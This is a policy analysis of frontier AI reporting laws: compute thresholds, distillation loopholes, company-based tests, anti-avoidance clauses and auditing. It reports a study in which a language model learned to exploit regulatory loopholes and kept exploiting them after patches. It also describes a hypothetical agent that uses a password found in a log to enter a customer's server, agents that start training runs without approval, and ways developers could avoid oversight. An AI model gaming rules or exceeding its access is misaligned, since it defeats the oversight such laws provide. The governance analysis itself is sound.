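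*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* anticipated this arrangement and called the unreleased teacher an "incognito" model. The simplest remedy it proposes is to cover every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, even if the teacher was never on sale. New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements, according to Cooley, but it is unclear whether those could extend to models outside the statute's definition.

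### When several companies train one model

The definition of a developer contains another gap. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. California's definition, as published by Counsel Stack, uses the same wording.

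Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and making the result a frontier model. On a literal reading of the statute, neither company has used 10^26 operations, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report. A court might instead attribute the original run to the second company, since the statute counts that run towards the model's total. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act avoids some of the difficulty by omitting the words about what the person has used. A clearer rule would name "the person whose training takes the model above the threshold".

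New York's law does cover companies that plan such a division together, because its definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Casper and colleagues similarly treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They would normally leave out the compute behind models that a developer gets free from others, since it is hard to trace and anyone can use those models. But a company could then publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. They therefore suggest counting the compute behind any model the same developer released within a set period, for example the previous six months. A company could still avoid this rule by waiting until the period has passed before it resumes training.

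### Weak points in a list of features

The feature-based clause drafted earlier for automated research requires developers to report before they let an AI system start a training run, change another model's training or change permissions without a person approving each action. Developers could try to avoid this requirement in at least four ways.

A developer can *rename the method*, for example by calling its overnight training "calibration". If the law doesn't define "training run", this is avoidance and may work. If the law defines a training run as any computation that changes a model's parameters, the new name makes no difference. A company that then tells the authority it has no such runs has made a false statement, which is evasion.

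A real change of method is harder to deal with. Yew and colleagues recount that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain plants with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". An AI system could likewise improve by rewriting its own instructions and tools, without any change to its parameters. A drafter could cover "any process that lastingly changes what an AI system can do", but that wording would also cover minor changes, such as giving the system a calculator.

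The word "start" has a similar weakness. An AI system might write a list of experiments that a simple script launches every night, in which case ordinary software technically starts the runs. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to wrap AI in conventional software for legal reasons. The phrase "start, or cause to start through other software" would cover this case and be almost as clear.

A developer can also *split a project* so that every run falls below the clause's minimum size, if it has one. This is avoidance if the law measures each run separately, but evasion if the law adds related runs together and the company describes them as unrelated. Much automated research consists of thousands of small experiments, so it could fall below the minimum without anyone intending it. A drafter could require all runs that start from the same model within 90 days to be counted together. Splitting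 a run across sites is a different problem, because it doesn't change how many operations the run uses. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that very large training runs could take place on hardware spread over many small sites, so regulators cannot rely on large data centres to reveal them.

The easiest method may be to keep an employee in the process as a nominal reviewer who approves everything. This is avoidance as long as the employee actually gives the approvals. Yew and colleagues call such a person a "human veneer" and note that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, so adding one may not reduce the risk at all.

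Successive drafts of New York's law show how small changes in wording can affect what a definition covers. An early version on the State Senate's website concerned a model that acts with "limited human intervention". The version that passed in 2025 changed this to "no meaningful human intervention", and the 2026 text refers to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". These phrases help define dangerous conduct rather than trigger reports on research, but drafters of a reporting rule face the same choice of words. If a supervisor glances at one in fifty of an agent's actions, human intervention is probably "limited". Under the 2026 wording, the company can argue that the glances are meaningful supervision, and one meaningful form of control may be enough to take the conduct outside the definition.

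The clause on automated research counts approval only if the approver has enough time and information to judge, so most nominal approval would not count. Replacing "enough time" with a figure, such as no more than 20 approvals an hour, would make the limit precise but would also encourage some companies to approve exactly 20.

A company can also *move the work to an affiliate or another country*. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to Cooley. A company could train and use a teacher model elsewhere and sell only the distilled student model in New York. California's law doesn't explicitly limit where it applies, but the state's courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside California.

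The EU AI Act covers foreign AI systems if people use their output in the Union. Yew and colleagues imagine a company that sends the output to an employee outside the EU, whose decision then affects people inside it. The company would argue that only a human decision had entered the EU. That argument might fail, because one of the Act's recitals states that the provision is meant to prevent circumvention. In a US biometric privacy case, Google argued that an Illinois law did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had uploaded the photographs from within the state.

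A developer avoids the law if it actually moves work to a place the law does not cover, and evades the law if it misstates where covered work takes place or who controls it. New York already adds affiliates' revenue together when deciding which developers are large, and it defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control. A reporting clause could use the same definition and cover work done "by or for" a developer or its affiliates anywhere, if the developer operates in the state. A joint venture that no partner controls would still be hard to classify, and a foreign government might object to its companies sending details of their research abroad.

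### The incentive not to look for incidents

An outcome-based rule lets a developer stay outside the definition in a different way, by choosing not to find out whether a reportable incident has happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that searching an internal AI system's logs costs $50,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a serious incident. Finding it early would save the company $2 million. The expected benefit is $100,000, so the company searches.

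Now suppose that reporting an incident costs the company $1.2 million in lawyers, investigations and publicity. The net benefit of finding an incident falls to $800,000, and the expected benefit of searching falls to $40,000, which is less than the cost of the search. The reporting duty has made the company less likely to know what its system did, and the company can truthfully tell the authority that it has discovered nothing.

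New York's 72-hour deadline, like those in the federal bills, can start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The wording does not require the developer to look for those facts.

Not looking is avoidance as long as the law doesn't require developers to monitor. A redraft could require them to keep and review certain logs, and start the deadline when a developer "knew, or would have known from that review". In the example, a $1 million fine, New York's maximum for a first violation, would make the search worthwhile if the company expected slightly more than a 1% chance of paying it. The rule would have to specify the logs and how often to review them, because otherwise a developer could never be sure it had looked hard enough.

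Summaries of risk assessments raise the same problem, since a company that does no assessments has nothing to summarise. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers how they assess risks from internal use. A developer that does no assessments might therefore be in breach of its own framework, but one that does a few shallow assessments probably would not be.

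### A language model that finds loopholes

Finding gaps like these used to require an expensive lawyer, but language models may make it much cheaper. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules that regulators had later amended to close loopholes, and removed the amendments. They then trained a mid-sized open model to score well in simulations of the old rules, without instructing it to look for loopholes. On average, its strategies matched 61.25% of the removed amendments.

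The training explains only part of this result. Without further training, the same model found 53.75% of the loopholes when given as many attempts. It may have read about some of them, since all were public. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the model found about 61% of the loopholes planted in invented worlds without the further training, and about 52% with it.

A second language model simulated the consequences and checked whether strategies matched the real amendments. Human reviewers agreed with its matches in 93 of 100 cases. The researchers present the work as evidence of how models can exploit rules. They did not test AI reporting laws, and a strategy that succeeded in the simulation might still fail before a judge.

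Each time the model exploited a gap, the researchers added a rule against that strategy. In longer runs on five sets of rules, the model often followed the wording of the new rule but kept using the same method. Many of the new rules prohibited the visible form of a strategy without addressing why it worked. A drafter who added "calibration" to a list of names for training would be making the same kind of repair, whereas a definition based on changes to parameters would apply whatever the developer called the activity.

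The companies covered by an AI reporting law own some of the best tools for finding loopholes, and they could use them to test a clause before it takes effect. Legislators could test a draft the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend such tests, with human experts checking every supposed loophole. A draft could still contain loopholes even if the model found none, because the model would have missed more than a third of the historical ones.

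### What anti-avoidance clauses cost in certainty

A drafter who expects the definition to have gaps can add a general clause against avoidance. Each such clause makes it harder for developers to know in advance what the law requires.

*Counting compute across a model's ancestry* would add the training of earlier versions and teachers to a new model's total. This would close the gap between successive developers and the distillation gap. The total can be calculated exactly if every ancestor's compute is public, but it often isn't, and a developer may not even know which models generated its training data. The law could require each developer to pass a running total to the next and allow a reasonable estimate when no total is available. Every descendant of a frontier model would also stay above the threshold, including the smallest adaptations, so the rule would need to exempt descendants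 that add little training and have no listed feature.

*Aggregating related projects* creates less uncertainty if the test is mechanical, such as whether the projects start from the same model within 90 days. Developers can avoid a mechanical test by staying just outside its limits, as they can with the six-month rule for open releases. An "acting in concert" test is harder to avoid, but two companies that share researchers and exchange results may not know whether it applies to them. Common control is the clearest basis for combining projects because companies already have to determine it for their accounts.

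A "substantially similar" clause, borrowed from the tax rules on listed schemes, would cover methods that differ from a listed one only in detail. It works best if the statute specifies what has to be similar. A company could apply "any arrangement that lets an AI system do substantially the same things without effective human approval" by checking the system's permissions, but "any method of substantially similar risk" would require the forecasts that feature-based definitions are meant to avoid. Developers who are unsure whether the clause covers them could file protective reports, as American tax advisers do.

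A *purpose test* would disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid reporting. Unlike the main benefit test in tax law, it depends on why a company chose one arrangement over another. It could easily apply to a run that stops at 9.99 × 10^25 operations for no technical reason. It would be much harder to apply to distillation, which makes models cheaper to run, or to a foreign data centre with cheaper electricity. The answer might depend on a few internal emails, and a company with mixed motives could not predict the result. Of the five clauses, this one reduces certainty the most, which is easier to justify if a company that fails the test only has to file the report and is not penalised for the original arrangement. The seizures under the American cash-reporting rules are a strong reason for that limit.

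*Liability for omission* would penalise a developer for leaving out a material fact as well as for stating a false one. New York's original act prohibited knowingly making materially misleading "statements or omissions" in the documents it required. The 2026 text prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and no longer mentions omissions. It also drops "knowingly", but protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Omissions can still make a report misleading, so the change does not excuse all of them. But a company now has a better defence if it describes a model's safeguards accurately and never mentions that the model has a frontier teacher.

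A general duty to disclose everything "material" would leave developers guessing what an official might later consider important, and many would attach every document they had. Fixed questions would avoid most of that uncertainty. They could cover whether the model was trained on another model's outputs, whether an affiliate did any of the work, and whether the developer has divided the project since its last report. A developer that left an answer blank would know it had broken the rule.

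## Should the rule name the company instead of the activity?

A law could cover large developers and require them to report on all their frontier work. This would be harder to avoid than a rule based on training runs, because a developer can rename a run, split it or replace it with distillation more easily than it can stop spending billions of dollars a year on AI. California already uses a company's revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties, but only after a model has crossed the compute threshold. A fully company-based rule would apply whether or not the developer had such a model.

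### The argument for regulating companies

The fullest case for this approach is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper in which Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, which works because drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of the law applies to the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used model stays safe only if the company keeps monitoring it.

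Some of the dangers they describe don't come from any particular model. A company might fail to guard an algorithmic secret, letting a foreign government build powerful models of its own, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Other dangers come from combining models. A capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of pathogens could work with a much weaker model that has that knowledge, although neither would be very dangerous alone. Dozens of small models running together could be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses a compute threshold.

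They also argue that companies are easier to define than training runs. In one of their examples, a covered model doing automated research discovers a new architecture, and the developer uses that architecture to train a second model with too little compute to cross the threshold. A law based on models has to specify whether the second model is covered because of where its design came from, and whether the same applies to its successors. A law based on companies covers the developer in either case.

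Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and expect that group to change much more slowly than the models do.

A spending total still needs counting rules, because a company that uses the same data centre for training and for serving customers has to decide how much of the cost is research. These rules matter less than they do for compute, because few companies spend close to the threshold, and one that spends $8 billion a year exceeds it under any reasonable method.

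### Company tests in law and in bills

Nearly all existing tests combine a company's size with a condition about its models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal published in June, does this with a lower compute threshold than the American laws use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, applies its revenue test to a single AI system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

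| Text | Condition on the model | Condition on the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, extra duties | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, base tier | Above 10^26 operations | None | Bill in House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Same bill |
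| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Same bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing costs | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year, if offered to others | Bill in House committee |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 operations | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Company proposal |
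| Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause | None | More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Illustration in a paper |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each tier of the FRONTIER Act adds duties to those of the tier below. Developers in the base tier publish a report on each new model they deploy and notify the government of incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, undergo an annual audit, register with the Commerce Department and regularly summarise the risks of their internal use of models. Very large developers must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, including for internal use.

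Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the bill focuses on a handful of companies, not start-ups. That describes the upper tiers better than the base tier, which would include any start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a Commerce Department official could raise but not lower the compute and dollar thresholds. The official could therefore adjust for inflation and growing budgets, but not for a fall in the cost of building a dangerous model.

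Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But Trahan was reworking the bill by then and might advance it without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). She released a summary of her version on November 19, without bill text.

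Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but passing one will still be hard, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), partly because President Trump resists anything that might hold back the industry.

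Anthropic's framework also led to a draft bill, which the company shared privately with members of Congress. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early draft and one of several competing proposals. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, within days of the leak, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

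### A well-funded laboratory without sales

A company can train a frontier model years before it has any revenue. In April 2025, investors valued the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, although it had no product. Under California's law, such a laboratory becomes a frontier developer once it starts a large enough training run, but the extra duties don't apply while it has no revenue. So it doesn't have to send the state summaries of the risks of using its models internally, even if that is the only way it uses them. It also doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it deploys a model. The state might therefore hear nothing from the laboratory before a serious incident.

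A spending test closes this gap, but only if it can apply to a company with no revenue. Anthropic's framework joins the two tests with "or", and Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause doesn't mention revenue, so both texts would cover the laboratory. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require revenue and spending together. A laboratory that spent $9 billion over three years and sold nothing would stay in the base tier. It would enter the "large" tier once its sales over three years exceeded $50 million. Replacing "both" with "either" in the bill would remove the gap, though it would also bring in some companies with high sales and little research.

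The differences are easier to see with four invented companies, each with the same revenue and spending for three years.

| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer: $20 billion revenue, $15 billion AI spending a year, model at 10^27 | All duties | Very large | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory without sales: $3 billion AI spending a year, model at 5 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Base tier | Covered | Covered |
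| Mid-sized developer: $80 million revenue, $400 million AI spending a year, model at 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Large | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biology company: $5 million revenue, $20 million AI spending a year, model at 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The mid-sized developer reaches the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier because the bill adds up three years of spending. This makes its $1 billion floor about a third as high as a $1 billion annual floor would be.

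Ball and Ramakrishnan count planned spending, so their rule could apply to a new laboratory before it has spent most of the money. The FRONTIER Act counts only past spending, but each company's tier is recalculated on the first day of every month. The bill also disregards how companies account for their spending. If a company bought $900 million of chips for training and spread the cost over five years, its accounts would show $180 million a year, but the bill would count the full $900 million.

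The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test works badly for new technology. A system that went on sale in January cannot have earned $500 million in the previous calendar year, so its operator could offer it to the public for most of a year before the bill applied.

### Affiliates, small firms and incumbents

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners, for example, and labour law can treat separate firms as one integrated enterprise. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that such a scheme would be obvious.

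It is safer to put the answer in the statute, as the FRONTIER Act does by adding affiliates' revenue and spending together. But its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might well include such subsidiaries anyway, but a company's lawyers could argue that they don't count.

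Contractors are harder to deal with. Under the bill, a developer's payments to an outside laboratory count towards the developer's spending, but the laboratory remains a separate company. If the laboratory trains a model for the developer, it isn't clear that the developer's duties extend to that model. The "by or for" wording suggested earlier for affiliates would help with contractors too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the problem of small firms more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the largest companies will miss them. They would still keep the company rule, because the most advanced developers would create risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They mention a separate rule for a second group of companies, if the group is small enough, and limits on who may possess powerful models, which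 would threaten personal liberty. The invented biology company already poses this problem. No dollar threshold that spares ordinary start-ups will cover it, but a listed feature such as training on the genomes of dangerous viruses could.

Another objection is that large companies will favour rules that suit them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that Anthropic's leaked draft bill reads like business interests winning out over safety concerns. He mostly criticises what the draft would require of companies and the government. For example, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

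A company test with a high dollar threshold puts the burden on established firms and exempts most of their challengers, so it doesn't fit the usual version of this objection, that established firms use regulation to keep out newcomers. Newcomers may still be at a disadvantage if customers treat government attention as approval. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes this worry among smaller and open-source laboratories, though about the White House's voluntary scheme for examining models before release. The public register of large developers that the FRONTIER Act would create might have a similar effect.

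### Which of the company's activities?

Banks are the best example for regulating companies, but they also show the limits of the approach. American law covers banks as companies, but it still has to specify which transactions they must report, such as cash above $10,000 and anything suspicious. An AI developer that knows the law covers it would likewise still need to know what to report.

Requiring a company to report "all frontier work" would be unworkable. If its agents start 1,000 experiments a day, reporting each one would take 365,000 notices a year. The company could instead file one notice a year stating that it trains frontier models and uses them for research. That notice would be accurate, but officials would learn nothing new from it.

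Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest two kinds of disclosure. At regular intervals, a covered developer would say whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or deploys, and how it had looked for them. A company that hadn't looked would have to admit it. This has an advantage over the California and Illinois laws, because nobody has to decide whether a model is "new or substantially modified".

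Between those reports, the developer would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. The developer would have to forecast those effects, and it may not consider letting a model start training runs without approval a major decision. If the law lists that permission as a reportable feature, the developer has to report it whatever effects it expects.

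The FRONTIER Act has a related gap. Developers would have to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, but the bill defines "deploy" as supplying a model to third parties, and a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed. Giving an internal model control over the company's training code would therefore not require such a report. Large developers would have to summarise their assessments of internal risks every three months, but the bill doesn't list which internal uses those summaries must describe.

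According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and undergo audits of it. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing much of the work of building its successors, with little human involvement. Hashim says Anthropic's draft also includes provisions on the risks of automated AI research. Both proposals start from the size of the company, but their drafters still had to name an activity. "Little human involvement" will also need a definition, and it raises the same questions about nominal approval as the feature-based clause on automated research.

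A company test makes the list of features easier to write. If the law covers ten large developers, the list no longer has to separate OpenAI from a doctoral student with a coding agent. It can include features that would be far too common for a rule covering everyone, such as distillation from a frontier model, because the makers of homework apps fall outside the law. Companies also gain less from avoiding the list, since one that redesigns a project to escape an item still has to file its regular reports, and an official can ask about the project. But if a legislature applies the whole list only to large companies, the biology company won't have to report, even though its training data is the reason for concern.

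## How can features, thresholds and incidents be combined in one rule?

One statute can combine a company size threshold, a list of features and a list of incidents if each has a different task. The size threshold identifies which developers officials should watch, but not what those developers are about to do. The list of features identifies those activities, but on its own it would also cover a doctoral student using a coding agent. The list of incidents can cover failures that the drafters did not foresee, which the other two would miss.

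### The rule, step by step

The size floor determines who has to check their activities against the list. Suppose it covers any developer that, counting its affiliates, spends more than $100 million a year on AI research or trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer registers with the authority every year and names each run above 10^26. The floor applies to the developer, not the project, so a large company has to check its small runs too. The floor is much lower, at 10^23 operations, for anyone who trains on the genomes of viruses that infect people, because otherwise the hypothetical biology company would never have to check the list.

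The features determine which activities the developer reports in advance. Before it starts an activity with any one listed feature, such as letting an AI system start training runs without a person approving each one, the developer sends the authority a short notice of the kind described earlier. It doesn't have to wait for an answer. The authority can ask for more detail, and it gives each notice a number, as tax authorities do with tax schemes reported to them. The developer then updates the scale of the activity in a quarterly return, for example when ten agents become ten thousand.

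A developer must file an urgent incident report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that someone has taken a model's weights, or that an AI system has left its authorised environment or used credentials nobody gave it. This duty applies even if nobody was hurt. Developers below the floor have to report only serious harm that has occurred.

The hypothetical developer that was planning its training run in March is above the floor. Its existing model will write training exercises that no person approves, so the developer files a notice before the run. It files a second notice before it lets the new model run experiments on its own. In November, an agent finds a password in a log file and uses it to enter a customer's server. The developer reports this within 72 hours and cites the second notice's number, so an official can compare the permissions described in that notice with what the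 agent did.

### What existing texts combine

Most laws and bills join a size floor to incident reports and leave out advance notice of features.

| Text | Size floor | Features reported in advance | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for extra duties | None | Required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 operations | None, though the Commission can use features to add a model | Required |
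| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Biological data, which lowered the floor to 10^23 | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending tiers | None | Required |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Models that the Commerce Secretary designates | None, though developers report dangerous capabilities once they know of them | Required |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | 10^26 operations | None | None |
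| ARI's blueprint (proposal) | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | None, but a filing within four business days of discovering a major change in research automation | Required |

ARI's blueprint comes closest to using features, thresholds and incidents together. Replacing its undefined word "material" with a list of permissions would let it require the filing on research automation before the change.

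Some drafters have tried to use the incident layer in place of the missing layer. The original text of New York's act, published by the New York State Senate, counted certain events as safety incidents if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Reports could therefore come before any harm, but only after the event. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would instead combine testing before deployment with voluntary incident reports, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

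The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has a long definition of "adverse AI incident" that includes scheming, attempts to subvert shutdown, and any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions. But the bill uses the definition only to guide a government testing programme, and would not require developers to report such incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, argued that lawmakers should add reports of adverse events because testing alone is not enough.

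### Five activities under four rules

The table compares the rules on five invented activities. The compute-only rule has a threshold of 10^26 operations, the feature-only rule uses the features discussed earlier with no minimum size, and the incident-only rule requires a report when something has gone wrong. Nothing has gone wrong yet in any of the five activities.

| Activity | Compute only | Features only | Incidents only | Layered rule |
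|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Report | No report | No report | Entry in the register |
| Model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, distilled from a frontier model | No report | Report | No report | Advance notice |
| Agents doing much of a laboratory's research, with no new training run | No report | Report | No report | Advance notice |
| University fine-tuning an open model to use tools | No report | Report | No report | No report |
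| Narrow video model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Report | No report | No report | Entry in the register |

The general model is an ordinary chatbot. Its developer used no listed method and will release it as soon as testing ends. A feature-only rule would therefore give the authority no information about it, even though a model this large may have abilities that nobody predicted. With the register, the authority would at least know that the model exists. Such a case would be rare, because a frontier developer in 2026 would probably let agents write some of the training data or use the model internally before release. Either choice would require an advance notice under the layered rule.

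A large company made the distilled model from an internal teacher without safeguards. Training the student took only a twentieth of the compute threshold, so a compute-only rule misses it unless the law also counts the teacher's training compute. The layered rule covers the student whatever the size of its training run, because the company is above the floor.

By contrast, a start-up with a budget of $2 million that distils a public frontier model by paying for its answers is below the floor and files nothing, even if it has collected mainly answers about hacking. This is the layered rule's most serious gap. A drafter could narrow it by requiring the frontier model's owner, which is above the floor, to report customers who collect the model's outputs on a large scale.

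A compute threshold gives the authority no new information when agents do a laboratory's research, because this doesn't change any model's total training compute. The other two rules that require a report do so only because the agents can change training code without a person's approval. If people approved each change, neither rule would require a report, even if the agents had written all the code. Besides the permissions the company has already reported, the quarterly return should therefore cover the share of research compute that agents use, as ARI proposes.

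The university trains its model for hours at a time on live websites, which is a listed feature, so a feature-only rule treats it like a frontier company. The layered rule leaves it out, and the authority loses little, since many people can already use a small open model with a web browser. A compute-only rule like California's could still cause trouble, because it also counts the original training run. If the open model took more than 10^26 operations to train, lawyers would have to ask whether the university had become a frontier developer.

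The video model shows the opposite fault in a compute threshold. Video takes a lot of computation, but the total doesn't show whether the model can write software or plan experiments. The developer could argue that it is exempt from California's law, which covers only "foundation models". Under the layered rule, the developer makes one entry in a register and confirms that the project has no listed feature, which leaves less to dispute.

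The incident-only rule requires no report here because no incident has occurred yet. If the laboratory's agents later broke into another company's server, the incident-only and layered rules would both require a report, but officials would already have a description of the agents' permissions only under the layered rule.

These five cases were invented to make the differences between the rules clear. They don't show how common each situation is, and a rule that does well on all five could still produce too many notices if its list were badly drafted.

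### Checking training runs

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues treat a developer understating a declared training run as a separate problem from a developer declaring nothing.

For a declared run, officials can compare the hardware and formula estimates of compute and add a third based on electricity use. A gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of a breach. But estimates based on honest data can differ by a factor of two, so officials might not notice if a company used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and declared 9 × 10^25. They would also miss false figures that were consistent with each other, because every estimate depends on data from the company.

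Cloud providers could supply independent data from their billing and performance records, which show how many chips a customer used, for how long, and whether the chips had the fast connections that a large training run requires. But a developer could split the work among several providers or own the provider. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would need other governments' help. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily request the records as proof of compliance.

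Finding an undeclared run requires first finding the chips. Governments could make cloud providers identify their largest customers, as banks do, and could keep a map of large computing clusters based on company statements, chip sales and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how well such methods would work for international agreements and conclude that detecting hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as the necessary computing power shrinks. In one public effort, Epoch AI located the facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government could probably do better.

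According to the same paper, satellites reliably detect facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations but only two weeks to train the distilled model in the table. A developer could therefore easily hide a distillation run at a site too small to detect reliably, but a run above the American threshold would be slow there.

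Erben and colleagues propose comparing test scores with declared compute to find under-reported training. The same comparison could point to unreported distillation, which is a listed feature. An official who found a model that scored unusually well for its declared compute would have both explanations to investigate.

### Checking features that leave no hardware trace

Chips run in much the same way whether a person or an AI agent started the job, so an auditor needs the company's internal records to check who started it. The quality of those records varies by feature.

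| Feature | Most useful record | What the record may not show |
|---|---|---|
| AI research without human approval | Permission settings, job logs and approval times | Whether the approver understood the request |
| Long tasks with live tools | Network settings and logs of outgoing traffic | Connections through a supplier's systems |
| Training that makes reasoning less readable | Scoring rules in the training code | Gradual drift that nobody intended |
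| Distillation | Data sources and the teacher's usage logs | AI-written text bought from a data supplier |

Auditors can detect nominal approval fairly well from job logs. If the logs show who requested each training run, who approved it and when, an auditor can look for approvals given within seconds of the request. The auditor can check a random sample instead of every approval. A sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one nominal approval if 5% of approvals are nominal, but only a 45% chance if 1% are, so finding rare cases requires a larger sample.

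A company could start some runs outside its normal system, and these would be missing from both the log and the sample drawn from it. The auditor should therefore compare the log with the cluster's own usage records and ask about any hours that no logged job explains. Hardware data can help find missing runs, even though it doesn't show who approved them.

When a company distils another company's model, both have records of it, and either set can reveal a gap in the other, as separate reports by advisers and taxpayers do in American tax law. A company that distils its own internal model holds all the records, so the checks are weakest for internal models, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

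ARI would make developers keep internal records and would penalise those that don't. Government examiners would work with each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do with the largest banks. ARI thinks no healthy market for private auditors exists yet, so it would add them only later. Developers would pay the auditors through a fund that the regulator runs, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Both rules are useful because an auditor that depends on one rich client has a reason to overlook problems.

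Protected whistleblowers can report what the records leave out, such as an instruction to approve everything or to move a project to an unmonitored cluster. The EU AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches, and under ARI's blueprint a disclosure could prompt an examination. A precise list of features makes such disclosures easier, because an engineer can tell whether agents start training runs without approval but may not know whether the company has "materially increased catastrophic risk". Still, a secret project may involve so few people that the company could easily guess who had talked, and each of them would know this.

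### Bills without the power to investigate

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department request code, training data, model weights and details of the training process. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run as a developer, so this penalty seems to apply even before an external release. Kwon and Casper, however, read the bill's enforcement provisions as applying only after one.

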